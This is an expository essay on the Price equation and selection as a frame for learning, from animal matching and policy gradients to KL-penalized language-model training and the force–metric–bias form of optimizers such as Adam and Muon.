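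Specific models built on the law can be wrong, so they offer better tests. Borgstede and Eggert derive explanations of several known findings, including blocking and matching. In blocking, an animal that already expects food after a light learns little about a tone added to the light. In matching, animals divide their choices between two options in proportion to the rewards they get from each. *The Covariance Based Law of Effect* (Borgstede and Luque, 2021) models how matching changes when an animal has to wait for rewards after switching options.

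Matching shows how a covariance rule differs from the simpler idea that reward strengthens behaviour. Suppose a pigeon gets 30 pellets from 60 pecks on the left key and 20 pellets from 40 pecks on the right. Both keys yield half a pellet per peck, so choosing left has zero covariance with food. The division of pecks is therefore stable under the covariance rule, whereas a rule that strengthened each choice by its total reward would keep strengthening both.

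*Reward expectations direct learning and drive operant matching in Drosophila* compares such rules in a model of learning in the fruit fly's brain. Rules that subtracted the expected reward, the expected stimulus or both led to matching. With a rule that subtracted neither, the simulated flies' choices did not follow the rewards. These results support a covariance rule for learning, but the rules concern connections between neurons and do not depend on a link between reward and evolutionary fitness.

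Researchers who accept a covariance law still disagree about what it describes. *Behavior, Process, and Evolution in the Multiscale Molar Paradigm* holds that food induces the activities that go with it, and rejects the idea that reinforcement strengthens separate responses. The psychologist J. J. McDowell regards learning and evolution as one process repeated at different scales. According to Borgstede, José Burgos finds Skinner's analogy misleading because natural selection also shapes the mechanisms of learning. This is a reason not to treat learning and evolution as unrelated examples of one principle, but it does not rule out selection at both levels.

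*A generalized Price equation for fuzzy set-mappings* again treats observed behaviours as the members of the population, and adds the link between them that Borgstede found missing in Baum's version. It connects each behaviour to later ones in proportion to the reinforcement that followed it. Reinforced behaviours therefore have more descendants by definition, so the selection term cannot be evidence that reinforcement works.

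### The policy gradient as a covariance

A policy assigns a probability to each available action. A softmax policy has an adjustable number, called a logit, for each action and makes the action's probability proportional to the exponential of its logit. Let πₐ be the probability of action a, yₐ its logit and rₐ its reward.

When yₐ rises, ln πₐ rises at the rate 1 − πₐ, and the log-probability of every other action falls at the rate πₐ. The general identity from the previous section gives the slope of expected reward as the covariance between reward and these rates. They are 1 for action a and 0 for the others, minus the constant πₐ, which does not affect a covariance. The average reward that comes from action a is πₐrₐ, so

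dE(r)/dyₐ = Cov(r, d ln π/dyₐ) = πₐrₐ − πₐr̄ = πₐ(rₐ − r̄)

A program can estimate this slope without knowing every action's reward. It samples an action, multiplies the reward by the slope of that action's log-probability, and averages over many samples. The policy gradient method moves the logits along the estimated slope.

The policy gradient adds πₐ(rₐ − r̄) to the logit of action a, whereas the replicator equation, with reward as the growth rate, adds this amount to a type's share. For the policy to follow the replicator equation, each logit should change by rₐ − r̄, without the factor πₐ.

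Suppose a policy chooses between two actions with rewards 1 and 0, and picks the better one with probability 0.01. The average reward is then 0.01. A policy-gradient step of size 1 raises the better action's logit by 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099 and lowers the other's by the same amount, so the log-odds rise by about 0.02 and the better action's probability rises to 0.0102. The replicator rule changes the logits by 0.99 and −0.01, so the log-odds rise by 1 and the probability rises to 0.027.

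A larger step size cannot make the rules equivalent, because the difference between them depends on the probability. The table gives the time each rule takes to raise the better action's probability to 0.5, in continuous time with the same step size.

| Starting probability | Replicator rule | Policy gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.2 | 6.6 |
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 54 |
| 0.001 | 6.9 | 506 |

Tilman Börgers and Rajiv Sarin had shown in 1997 that a different learning rule does lead to the replicator equation. In their rule, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the learner moves the probability of the chosen action toward 1 by a fraction of the remaining distance equal to the reward. The other probabilities shrink in proportion. The expected change in the probability of action a is πₐ(rₐ − r̄), and as the steps get smaller, the learner's path approaches that of the replicator equation.

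Hennes, Morrill and colleagues prove in *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) that the policy gradient is nevertheless related to selection. Taking a single gradient step on the parameters toward the shares that a small replicator step would produce gives the policy gradient. The policy gradient therefore moves the policy only part of the way toward those shares, and for rare actions that part is small.

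### When rare actions become useful

This slowness matters most when rewards change. Hennes and colleagues illustrate this with matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if two coins show the same side. The opponent plays heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest. By the switch, a policy-gradient player has almost stopped playing tails, so its logit for tails recovers slowly. If the game also has a third action that always loses for the player, the policy-gradient player's shortfall compared with the best fixed action grows in proportion to the length of the game, while that of a player following the discrete replicator rule stays roughly constant.

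Hennes and colleagues obtained the replicator rule for neural networks by changing one line of the policy gradient algorithm. This is equivalent to using the natural gradient for the final softmax and the ordinary gradient everywhere else. They trained small networks on two simplified forms of poker and a bidding game, and reversed the rewards at intervals. The replicator version approached equilibrium play faster than the policy gradient version and ended closer to equilibrium.

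The replicator rule has a disadvantage when the program learns from sampled actions. In the example with two actions, the program tries the better one only once in 100 samples. To get the right average, the replicator rule has to divide that action's reward by 0.01, so the single sample raises the log-odds by 100. The policy gradient's factor of πₐ cancels this division, and the same sample raises the log-odds by 1.98. *Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Morrill, Bowling and colleagues, 2022) attributes the replicator version's higher variance to this division, and proposes capped estimates that allow a range of compromises between the two methods.

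### Comparing answers in groups

When engineers train a language model by reinforcement learning, the prompt is the situation and the whole answer can count as the action. Group-relative methods such as GRPO sample several answers to the same prompt and turn their rewards into z-scores, which they use as weights. If four answers get rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the answer with reward 1 gets a weight of 1.73 and each of the others gets −0.58. The program multiplies each weight by the gradient of that answer's log-probability with respect to the parameters, and averages the products.

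In the Price equation, the same rewards give relative fitnesses of 4, 0, 0 and 0. Subtracting 1 leaves 3, −1, −1 and −1, and dividing by their standard deviation of 1.73 gives the weights above. For a single prompt, the basic update is therefore the selection term, with the slope of log-probability as the trait, divided by the standard deviation of relative fitness. If all four answers are correct or all four are wrong, the rewards do not vary and the prompt contributes nothing to the update.

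The division gives more weight to prompts on which success is rare, but it does not turn the update into the replicator rule. When a correct answer has a probability of 0.01, about 96% of groups of four contain none. In the model with two actions, the log-odds then rise by an average of 0.034 per step, compared with 0.02 for the plain policy gradient and 1 for the replicator rule. (GRPO as used in practice also limits the size of each change in probability and may include a KL penalty.)

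### A KL penalty and one step of selection

A model trained only to maximize reward would end up giving all its probability to the highest-scoring answers. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse, and point out that it would happen even if the reward were a perfect measure of quality. Engineers often discourage it by subtracting a penalty for moving away from the reference policy π₀, usually the model as it was before this training. The quantity to maximize is then

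E(r) − β D(π‖π₀)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. To find the maximum, define a new distribution by

π\*(x) = π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where x is an answer and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for r gives r = β ln(π\*/π₀) + β ln Z. Substituting this into the quantity above cancels π₀ and leaves

β ln Z − β D(π‖π\*)

Only the second part depends on π, and it is highest when π equals π\*. So the best policy is the reference policy after one round of selection in which an answer's fitness is exp(r/β).

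Suppose a reference model gives two answers equal probability, their rewards are 0 and 1, and the penalty coefficient β is 1/ln 3, or about 0.91. The fitnesses are then 1 and 3, so the probabilities become 0.25 and 0.75, as in the running example. Halving β is equivalent to a second round of selection because it squares the fitnesses, as it squared the coins' likelihoods. Removing the penalty is equivalent to endless rounds, so the model collapses onto the answer with reward 1.

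Korbak and colleagues interpret the same formula as Bayesian updating, with the reference policy as the prior, r/β as the log-likelihood, and training as variational Bayes. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a version of the proof for the whole sequence of states an agent passes through.

The likelihood can be a real probability. Subtracting 1 from both rewards in the example leaves the best policy unchanged and makes the values of exp(r/β) 1/3 and 1. Someone could then sample answers from the reference model, keeping every copy of the better answer and each copy of the worse one with probability 1/3. Three quarters of the surviving answers would be the better one, without any training. Korbak and colleagues discuss this kind of filtering, which is also selection in Price's sense, as another way to sample from the posterior.

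They argue that the Bayesian view separates the problem of a bad target distribution from the problem of training that fails to reach its target. For example, suppose a reward model mistakenly gives a useless answer a score of 2 and everything else a score of 1, and the reference policy produces the useless answer once in a million times. The best policy produces it about 2% of the time if β is 0.1, and 99.8% of the time if β is 0.05. Better optimization would only bring the model closer to this bad target.

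It is less clear how well the formula describes actual training. It is exact only at the optimum, and *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training once the model has moved a given distance from its starting point. A model stopped early need not match π\* for any value of β.

Korbak and colleagues also mention that reward rises during training roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the reference, an experimental result that their account does not yet explain. The selection formula gives such a relation for small steps. The gain in reward is then about the variance of the reward divided by β, and the divergence is about half that variance divided by β², so the gain is about √(2 × variance × divergence). In the example with two answers, this approximation gives a gain of 0.256,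 and the true gain is 0.25. But the formula describes optimal policies for different values of β, whereas the experiments tracked models still in training.

### Answers that share parameters

A language model computes the probabilities of all its answers from the same parameters, whereas the softmax policy with two actions has a separate logit for each action. Rewarding one answer therefore also changes the probability of answers the program never sampled, including answers to different prompts.

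Suppose a model can give three answers, A, B and C, each with an initial probability of 1/3. A and B share one logit, so they always have equal probabilities. A gets a reward of 1, and B and C get 0. β is again 1/ln 3.

| Answer | Reward | Before | One exact selection step | Best policy with a shared logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.333 | 0.6 | 0.388 |
| B | 0 | 0.333 | 0.2 | 0.388 |
| C | 0 | 0.333 | 0.2 | 0.224 |

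Exact selection would lower the probability of B, but the model can raise the probability of A only by raising that of B too. B therefore gains probability while C, which has the same reward, loses it. Korbak and colleagues allow for this by noting that the posterior may lie outside the set of distributions a model can represent. Training then finds, at best, the closest distribution within that set.

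The Price equation still balances, because B's relative fitness of 1.16 is calculated from the outcome. Frank likewise allows for constraints that prevent shares from following performance. Relative fitness then differs from relative performance, so the rewards alone do not determine it.

Animals also generalize from rewarded behaviour to similar behaviour. *A generalized Price equation for fuzzy set-mappings* can include this by linking a reinforced behaviour to later ones according to their similarity. In the table, one could count some of the later B answers as descendants of A. The reward would then determine how many descendants A has, and the change from A to B would belong to transmission, like a mutation. But to predict the result, one would need to know which answers the network treats as similar, and that changes with its parameters.

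## Writing gradient descent and its optimizers in the same form

A language model's possible answers form a population, but its parameters do not. To put updates of a single list of parameters in the same form as selection, Frank derived the force–metric–bias law, which he published in the journal *Entropy* in October 2025:

Δθ = Mf + b + ξ

The force f is the slope of performance with respect to each parameter, and the metric M is a matrix that rescales that slope. The bias b contains other systematic changes, and the noise ξ has a mean of zero.

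### From the Price equation to the law

The derivation starts from Price's form of the selection term, a slope multiplied by a variance. Here the trait is a parameter θ, and f is the slope of the best-fitting line of relative fitness against it. With several parameters, f becomes a list of slopes, each with the other parameters held fixed, and the variance becomes a matrix M of variances and covariances:

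Cov(w, θ) = Mf

Biologists call this the Lande equation. Suppose members have two traits, each with a value of 0 or 1. Half the members have a 1 for the first trait, half have a 1 for the second, and 70% have the same value for both. Each trait then has a variance of 0.25, and the covariance between them is 0.1. If only the first trait affects fitness, with a slope of 1, then f = (1, 0) and Mf = (0.25, 0.1). The average of the second trait also rises, even though that trait doesn't affect fitness, because members with a 1 for the second trait tend to have a 1 for the first.

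The transmission term takes one more step. Since w averages 1,

E(wΔθ) = Cov(w, Δθ) + E(Δθ)

Frank again writes the covariance as a matrix times a slope, Cβ, and uses γ for the average change, so b = Cβ + γ. In the first worked example, the second type's offspring had values 0.2 below their parents', and the transmission term b was −0.15. The unweighted average change, γ, is −0.10. The changes have a variance of 0.01, and the slope of fitness against them is −5, so Cβ is the remaining −0.05. It is negative because the fitter type loses value.

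The last term is noise. The two Price terms already add up to the whole change, so a separate noise term fits only if Mf and b describe expected changes. Suppose two equally common types, with trait values 0 and 1, inherit perfectly and are expected to leave one and three offspring. Their expected shares are (0.25, 0.75), but chance makes them (0.27, 0.73). The average trait value rises by 0.23, which is the expected 0.25 plus noise of −0.02.

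### Shrinking the population to a point

So far the law describes the average of a population. To apply it to a single list of parameters, Frank lets the population narrow around its average. If fitness is smooth, the slope of the best-fitting line then approaches the ordinary gradient at that point. But the variance goes to zero, so the selection step σ²f does too, and in the limit selection no longer moves the average. If the slope is 1 and the standard deviation falls from 0.5 to 0.1 and then to 0.01, the step falls from 0.25 to 0.01 and then to 0.0001.

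Gradient descent still changes the parameters, so something has to take the place of the variance. Frank writes that in this limit the covariance matrices are "replaced by other aspects of geometric curvature". For plain gradient descent, the replacement is the step size, or learning rate.

Frank defends the replacement with an argument from sufficient statistics. M, f, C, β and γ are enough to calculate the expected change in the average, without knowing any member's share. The averages of two populations with different members but the same variance and slope change by the same amount. Frank concludes that the law also describes a single list of parameters, as long as we obtain the same quantities in some other way.

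The argument is right that 0.25 × 1 is 0.25 whether the 0.25 is a variance or a setting, but it doesn't explain why the setting should be 0.25. One can always invent a population with the required variance. For a single θ at 0.5 with a learning rate of 0.25, the two types of the running example, equally common at 0 and 1, have the right average and variance. But no such types exist in the training run, and the engineer could have chosen another rate. Later in his article, Frank describes "substituting chosen or alternatively calculated values" for the statistics of a population. In the single-vector law, therefore, the force is derived from the Price equation, but the metric is substituted for a population statistic.

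Gradient descent can also be described without the substitution, by letting selection act over many generations. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.01, so the variance is 0.0001, and mutation restores it after every round of selection. If the slope stays at 1, each generation moves the average by 0.0001, and 2,500 generations move it by 0.25. A narrow population therefore follows the gradient if it has enough time, and the learning rate corresponds to the variance multiplied by the number of generations.

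Some methods already include a probability distribution. A Kalman filter estimates a changing quantity, such as a ship's position, and represents the estimate as a bell curve. Frank shows that the filter's metric is the covariance of that curve before the new measurement, so the metric doesn't have to be supplied from outside. Suppose the estimate is 0.5 with a variance of 0.25, and an instrument with an error variance of 0.25 reads 1.5. The force is the difference between the reading and the estimate, 1, divided by the total variance, 0.5, which gives 2. The estimate moves by the metric times the force, 0.25 × 2 = 0.5, to 1.

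### The standard optimizers

The table gives the entries for five common methods. In each, the force is the current gradient g. η is the learning rate, λ and u are settings, m is a running average of gradients up to the previous step, v is a running average of squared gradients, and c is a small constant that prevents division by zero.

| Method | Metric M | Bias b |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | η | 0 |
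| Newton's method | 1/curvature | 0 |
| Gradient descent with weight decay | η | γ = −ηλθ |
| Polyak's momentum | η(1 − u) | γ = ηum |
| Adam | η/(√v + c) | Cβ, with C = M and β = um/(1 − u) |

Training on random batches of examples adds noise, because each batch gives a slightly different gradient. If the gradients of single examples have a standard deviation of 3, the average over a batch of 100 has a standard deviation of 0.3. With a learning rate of 0.1, the noise term ξ has a standard deviation of 0.03.

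Newton's method divides the slope by the curvature, the rate at which the slope changes. For the earlier loss (1 − θ)², it reaches the best value in one step. Its advantage over gradient descent grows when the curvature differs between directions. If the loss is x² + 100y², the curvatures are 2 and 200. Gradient descent is unstable in the y direction unless the learning rate is below 0.01, and at such a rate x gets less than 2% closer to its best value per step. Newton's method reaches the best values of both x and y in one step.

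Frank calls both Newton's matrix and a population's covariance matrix inverse-curvature metrics, but they measure the curvature of different things. Newton's matrix depends on how sharply performance curves. The covariance matrix depends on how sharply the distribution of members curves, and a narrower distribution has a sharper peak. Selection links the two curvatures only loosely. Suppose mutation adds a variance of 0.0001 in every direction in each generation, and log fitness has a curvature of 1 in one direction and 100 in another. If the distributions are bell-shaped, the variance settles at about 0.01 in the first direction and 0.001 in the second. A hundredfold difference in curvature produces only a tenfold difference in variance, so this population's steps differ from those of Newton's method.

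The two kinds of curvature can be made to agree. In *The Bayesian Learning Rule*, Khan and Rue (2021) derive Newton's method, stochastic gradient descent and RMSprop, a forerunner of Adam, from a single Bayesian rule. The rule uses natural gradients to fit a simple candidate distribution to a posterior, and different candidates lead to different algorithms. If the candidate is a Gaussian, its inverse variance follows the curvature of the loss, averaged over the Gaussian. *Handling the Positive-Definite Constraint in the Bayesian Learning Rule* (2020) explains that Khan and Rue get an online form of Newton's method by replacing averages over the Gaussian with values at its mean.

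Replacing a distribution with a single vector is also inexact, but we can calculate the error. For the loss θ⁴, the curvature at θ = 1 is 12, whereas its average over a normal distribution centered there with a standard deviation of 0.5 is 15. We can't calculate such an error when Frank replaces a variance with a learning rate, because the learning rate does not approximate anything.

Frank remarks that Adam's metric reflects the size of the gradient and its noise rather than inverse curvature. If a parameter's gradient is always 100, √v is 100 and the step is η. If the gradient is always 0.01, the step is still η. Noise shortens the average step. A gradient with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 3 has a root mean square of 3.16, so the average step is 0.32η. A loss that falls in a straight line has no curvature, but Adam still divides by its slope.

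*PolarGrad* (2025) nevertheless classes Adam among the methods that correct for curvature. This has some basis, because when the loss is a negative log-likelihood and the model fits the data, the average squared gradient of single examples equals the Fisher information, which measures curvature. But Adam divides by the square root of this average. In the earlier example with a Fisher information of 4, the natural gradient multiplies the slope by 1/4, while Adam's rule would multiply it by 1/2.

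### One step of momentum with weight decay

Weight decay pulls every parameter toward zero. Suppose the learning rate η is 0.1, u is 0.9, the current gradient is 1, the past average m is 0.5, λ is 0.01 and θ is 2. The parts of the step are

- force: 0.1 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.010
- momentum: 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.045
- weight decay: −0.1 × 0.01 × 2 = −0.002

and θ moves by 0.053, from 2 to 2.053. Only 0.010 of this is force, so about four fifths of the step counts as bias. That sounds as if the gradient hardly mattered, but the momentum consists entirely of earlier gradients. If the gradient were 1 at every step and there were no decay, m would approach 1 and the step would approach 0.1, exactly as in plain gradient descent. Nine tenths of it would still count as bias.

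The same movement of 0.053 fits the law in other ways.

| Choice of force | Metric | Force part | Bias part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current gradient, as in Frank's entry | 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.043 |
| Current gradient, full learning rate | 0.1 | 0.100 | −0.047 |
| Running average that includes the current gradient | 0.1 | 0.055 | −0.002 |
| Current gradient, metric fitted to the step | 0.053 | 0.053 | 0 |

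The bias helps, hinders or disappears depending on the convention chosen, so any statement about how much of a step is due to bias has to specify that convention.

Frank classifies momentum inconsistently. He puts it in γ for Polyak's method, where he says it has no association with performance, and in Cβ for Adam. Yet his Adam formula is Polyak's step multiplied by a metric and a constant. If √v + c equals 1 in the example, the force part is 0.1 and the momentum part is 0.45, each ten times its value in Polyak's method. Their ratio is the same, but Frank assigns momentum to a different part of the bias. A literal reading of the Price equation would put momentum in γ for both methods, because fitness cannot vary with only one vector, so Cβ is zero for the same reason the selection term is.

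The label for weight decay also depends on how we define performance. If we define it as U − ½λθ² instead of U, the pull toward zero becomes part of the slope, and therefore of the force. Under plain gradient descent, the update is the same with either definition.

Under Adam, putting the decay in the force instead of the bias changes the training, because the metric then rescales the decay along with the rest of the gradient. Suppose two parameters both equal 2, and √v is 0.1 for one and 10 for the other. With η and λ as before, decay in the force shrinks them by 0.02 and 0.0002 per step, while decay in the bias shrinks both by 0.002. AdamW, a widely used variant of Adam, puts the decay in the bias. Frank's form is useful here as a reminder to check which terms pass through the metric.

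### Any step that goes uphill fits

The last row of the table above, in which the metric absorbs the whole step, was easy to construct with one parameter. The same thing is possible with any number of parameters. Let f be the gradient of performance and d any step with d·f above zero, which means that the step improves performance to first order. Define

M = dd′/(d·f) + I − ff′/(f·f)

The primes here mark transposes, not later values, so dd′ is the matrix with dᵢdⱼ in row i and column j. I is the identity matrix. Multiplying the three parts of M by f gives d, f and −f respectively, so Mf = d.

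M must also be positive definite, which means that x·Mx is above zero for every x other than zero. Here

x·Mx = (x·d)²/(d·f) + [x·x − (x·f)²/(f·f)]

The bracket is the squared length of the part of x perpendicular to f, so it is never negative and is zero only when x is a multiple of f. If x = kf, the first term is k²(d·f), which is positive when k is nonzero, so M is a proper metric.

For the gradient (1, 0) and the step (1, 2), M has the rows (1, 2) and (2, 5). Its inverse gives the squared length 5a² − 4ab + b², under which this step was the steepest in the earlier example. Shoji and colleagues construct the inverse of such a matrix and prove that their construction yields every metric that works. They credit others with earlier results for continuous time. Many metrics work, because with n parameters M has n(n + 1)/2 separate entries and a single step gives only n equations. That leaves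 n(n − 1)/2 numbers free, or 499,500 for 1,000 parameters.

The proof also makes one of Frank's approximations unnecessary. He fits mirror descent, which takes steps in transformed parameters, into the law only for small steps. Suppose a method adds half the gradient to ln θ. If θ and the gradient are both 1, θ rises by 0.649, whereas Frank's metric gives 0.5. But 0.649 is also a valid metric, and using it makes the fit exact.

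Conversely, as *The Natural Gradient by Analogy to Signal Whitening* (2012) notes, multiplying a descent step by any positive definite matrix still gives a descent direction. So when the gradient is not zero, Mf alone excludes exactly the steps that are at right angles to the gradient or have a component against it. This is a weak restriction, since a step in a random direction has an even chance of satisfying it.

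Random steps need very distorted metrics. In a model with a million parameters, the cosine of the angle between a random direction and the gradient is typically about 0.001. Shoji and colleagues measure distortion by the ratio of a metric's largest to smallest squared lengths, and for such a step the least distorted metric has a ratio of about 4 million. Claiming that a method has a metric with a small ratio, or one fixed before the step is known, would exclude much more than claiming only that some metric exists.

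Adding the bias removes even the weak restriction, because for any step d and any metric M, we can set b = d − Mf. Momentum requires the bias because it can produce a step against the current gradient. If the current gradient in the worked example were −1 instead of 1, the step would be −0.010 + 0.045 − 0.002 = 0.033, which no positive metric could produce from a gradient of −1.

Shoji and colleagues handle momentum without a bias term by adding the velocity to the list of parameters. This also requires replacing the loss with a quantity that keeps falling, such as total energy. Momentum can raise the loss for a while, just as a ball rolling with friction can climb while its total energy falls.

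They also apply their construction to feedback alignment, a training method in which fixed random connections carry errors backward through a network. They trained a small linear network on images of handwritten digits and calculated metrics that relate its updates to the gradient. They interpret their results as support for the idea that the gradient is fundamental to all learning. But the construction works for any rule that improves performance in small steps, so it cannot show whether a brain or a network calculates a gradient.

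### Muon in Frank's form

Frank says that his law is not an empirical hypothesis, so the fact that it excludes nothing does not refute him. He values it as a way to understand, compare and design algorithms. He compares methods by where their information comes from. Newton's method uses one point, an evolution strategy uses many points at once, and Adam uses points that it visited earlier. Like Adam, a Kalman filter builds its metric over time, but it does so from an explicit model of how the system changes. These informative differences lie in how each method obtains M and b, which the law does not specify.

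Muon, an optimizer that Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, is a good test because it is recent and is not among Frank's examples. It treats a layer's parameters as a matrix W, so the gradient G is also a matrix. The singular value decomposition G = UΣV′ breaks the gradient into pairs of input and output directions, each with a strength called a singular value. *Orthogonal Witness Control for Muon Optimization via Sigmoid Spectral Reshaping* (2026) describes Muon's basic rule as keeping the directions and making all the singular values equal, so the step is proportional to UV′. A short calculation called the Newton–Schulz iteration approximates UV′ without a full decomposition, though *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026) notes that it fails for directions with very small singular values.

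Suppose the gradient of performance is a matrix with 3 and 0.1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Muon's step then has 1 and 1 on the diagonal. Multiplying the matching entries of the two matrices and adding the products gives 3.1. This is positive, so a metric exists, and the literature contains three. *PRISM* (2026) writes the step as the gradient multiplied by a matrix on the left or on the right. *Muon* (2025) uses a matrix on each side, which makes Muon without momentum identical to an older optimizer called Shampoo. The table shows the factor by which each version multiplies each entry of the gradient.

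| Entry | Gradient | Left | Right | Both sides | Step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 3 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Top right | 0 | 0.33 | 10 | 1.83 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 10 | 0.33 | 1.83 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 0.1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 1 |

The choice among these metrics doesn't affect the force part if the optimizer uses only the current gradient, but it does in practice, because Muon applies the same operation to a momentum matrix. Suppose the matrix with 3 and 0.1 on its diagonal is the total momentum, and the current gradient contributes 1 to its top-right entry while past gradients contribute −1. If we split the step as Frank does for Adam, the left version gives a force of 0.33 and a bias of −0.33 in that entry, while the right version gives 10 and −10. Both versions sum to zero, so Muon leaves that parameter unchanged either way. The force part of Muon's step is therefore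 not uniquely defined.

A different general form does determine the step. *Mousse* (2026) describes optimizers as steepest descent under a chosen norm, a rule for measuring the size of a step. Ordinary length gives gradient descent, and a weighted version of the largest change in any parameter approximates Adam. For Muon, the size of a step is its largest singular value. *Muon as a Residual Connection* (2026) repeats the derivation and shows that, among steps of size 1, UV′ gives the largest gain, equal to the sum of the gradient's singular values. In the example, that gain is 3.1, whereas a step along the gradient, scaled to the same size, gains 3.003. The same norm applies at every step, so this account needs no metric tailored to the current gradient.

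The norm account has also contributed more to optimizer design so far. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) describes Scion, a method that picks a norm for each block of parameters and derives scaling rules that carry over to wider networks. Frank's article classifies existing optimizers and suggests possible sources of refinements, such as Kalman filters.

The survey also warns against grouping Muon with second-order methods, which use the curvature of the loss, because Muon never estimates a Hessian, the matrix of curvatures. *PolarGrad* likewise says that Muon evens out the gradient's strength across directions and does not correct for curvature. The metric in Frank's law is typically inverse curvature, but describing Muon's metric that way would hide this difference.

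Curvature might still explain why Muon works. The survey cites a study by Liu and colleagues in which Muon matched AdamW with roughly 52% of the training computation, but notes that this result depends on their protocol and may not hold for every implementation. *When Is Muon Optimal?* (2026) examines a model of a single step in which curvature is averaged over random directions. If the size of the inputs varies continuously, Muon's direction is exactly optimal in this model only when the gradient's singular values are already equal, so that Muon has no differences to even out. A worst-case version of the model does favor Muon's direction.

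Experiments cast doubt on whether equal strengths matter. *Equal Steps, Unequal Curvature* (2026) cites work by Shumaylov and colleagues in which random or inverted strengths performed as well as equal ones. All of these steps fit Frank's law. If we swap the strengths in the example, so that the step has 0.1 and 3 on the diagonal, the sum is still positive (3 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.6), and the proof gives a metric for the step.

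## Testing whether the rewriting explains anything

Any improving step is in the direction of steepest ascent under some metric, so an optimizer's fit with Frank's law tells us almost nothing about that optimizer. The Price equation excludes even less, because it balances for any two collections once someone has linked their members. A claim that some process "is" selection therefore needs more support than a balanced equation. To judge such a claim, we can ask whether anyone measured fitness separately from the outcome, whether the terms predict the next step, whether a causal model accounts for the covariance, and whether any data could have failed to fit.

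### Measuring fitness apart from the outcome

As Frank notes, the Price equation looks the same whether someone started with the fitnesses or calculated them from the outcome, so a reader has to check where they came from.

The workshop report *Natural Selection beyond Life?* notes that fitnesses calculated from the outcome include chance, which can inflate the covariance. *The Generalized Price Equation*, by the economist Matthijs van Veelen (2024), gives an example with two parents. One carries a gene and has two offspring, and the other lacks the gene and has none. The gene's frequency rises from 0.5 to 1, and the slope of offspring number against the gene is 2. The equation balances because the slope times the gene's variance, 2 × 0.25, equals the rise of 0.5. But if the gene had no effect and each offspring came from a randomly chosen parent, both would still come from the carrier a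 quarter of the time.

Frank answers that Price meant his covariance to describe a whole population, not a sample from one. Van Veelen thinks a full count still leaves uncertainty. Suppose a genetic disorder affects one in a million births, and a doctor knows what happened to everyone born with it in the UK between 2000 and 2005. That is only a few people, so she still can't give a new patient reliable odds of reaching adulthood. Both are right, because a full count shows what happened in one population but not what the gene does.

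To answer the second question, a biologist could count the offspring in one half of a large population and use those counts to predict the new shares in the other half. In reinforcement learning, the program has the rewards before it updates the policy, so they can serve as an independent measure of fitness. But rewards do not always explain the result. In the example with a shared logit, an answer with no reward gained share.

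### Predicting the next step

A description is dynamically sufficient if the quantities it gives for one step are enough to calculate the next. In the running example, one type leaves one offspring and the other leaves three, their shares go from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.25, 0.75), and the selection term is 0.25. At least three processes could produce this first step.

- The offspring numbers are constant.
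- The second type depends on the first. Each of its members leaves three offspring multiplied by the ratio of the first type's share to the second's, while members of the first type always leave one.
- The seasons alternate, and the types swap offspring numbers every generation.

| Process | Offspring at the second step | Shares afterwards | Second selection term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant numbers | 1, 3 | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.15 |
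| Dependence on the first type | 1, 1 | 0.25, 0.75 | 0 |
| Alternating seasons | 3, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | −0.25 |

At the first step, every quantity in the Price equation and every measure of the information gained is the same for all three processes, so we can tell them apart only by knowing how fitness arises.

Frank does not consider this a flaw in the equation. He argues that dynamic sufficiency is a property of the assumptions someone brings to a problem, so the Price equation predicts as well as any other method that uses the same assumptions. Van Veelen and his co-authors agreed in 2012 that an identity cannot be dynamically sufficient or insufficient, though Frank complains that they presented his own point as an objection to his work.

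Keeping only summary statistics causes another difficulty, even when fitnesses are constant. A population's slope and variance are enough to calculate the next change in its average, which was Frank's argument for applying his law to single vectors, but they are not enough to calculate the change after that. Suppose half of one population has a trait value of −1 and half has 1, while in another population 80% have −0.5 and 20% have 2. Both have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. If a member with trait value z has a fitness of 1 + 0.25z, both averages rise by 0.25. In the next step, however, the first average rises by 0.22 and the second by 0.31, because selection has reduced the variance to 0.94 in the first population and increased it to 1.31 in the second, where the high values were rare.

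### Finding a causal model behind the covariance

Suppose half the members of an asexual population are dark and have an enzyme that helps them digest food, and the other half are pale and lack it. Members with the enzyme leave three offspring and members without it leave one, whatever their colour. Offspring inherit both traits, so dark members go from 0.5 to 0.75 of the population, and the selection term for colour is 0.25, the same as for the enzyme. But dyeing every member the same colour would not change how many offspring any of them leaves, whereas giving every member the enzyme would make those numbers equal. In the philosopher Elliott Sober's terms, there is selection *of* dark colour but no selection *for* it.

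If the traits sometimes occur apart, records can help separate their effects. Suppose 40% of members have both traits, 40% have neither, 10% are dark without the enzyme, and 10% have the enzyme but are pale. The selection term for colour is then 0.15. A regression of relative fitness on both traits gives a slope of 1 for the enzyme and 0 for colour, so the whole 0.15 comes from the covariance between the traits. Frank regards this method, called path analysis, as a natural extension of the Price equation. But someone who had not recorded the enzyme would find a slope of 0.6 for colour and might conclude that being dark helps. Choosing which traits to include therefore already requires some idea of what causes what.

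Okasha and Otsuka argue that a causal reading needs such assumptions even if we define selection as a covariance between trait and fitness. They test a causal reading by asking what would have happened without selection, or without changes in transmission. In the first worked example, the type with trait value 0 left one offspring, and the type with trait value 1 left three, whose trait values were 0.2 lower than their parents'. The average trait value rose by 0.10.

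- If the offspring had not lost any value, the average would have risen by 0.25. The loss therefore made a difference of −0.15, which is the transmission term.
- If both types had left equally many offspring, the average would have fallen by 0.10. Selection therefore made a difference of 0.20, although the selection term is 0.25.

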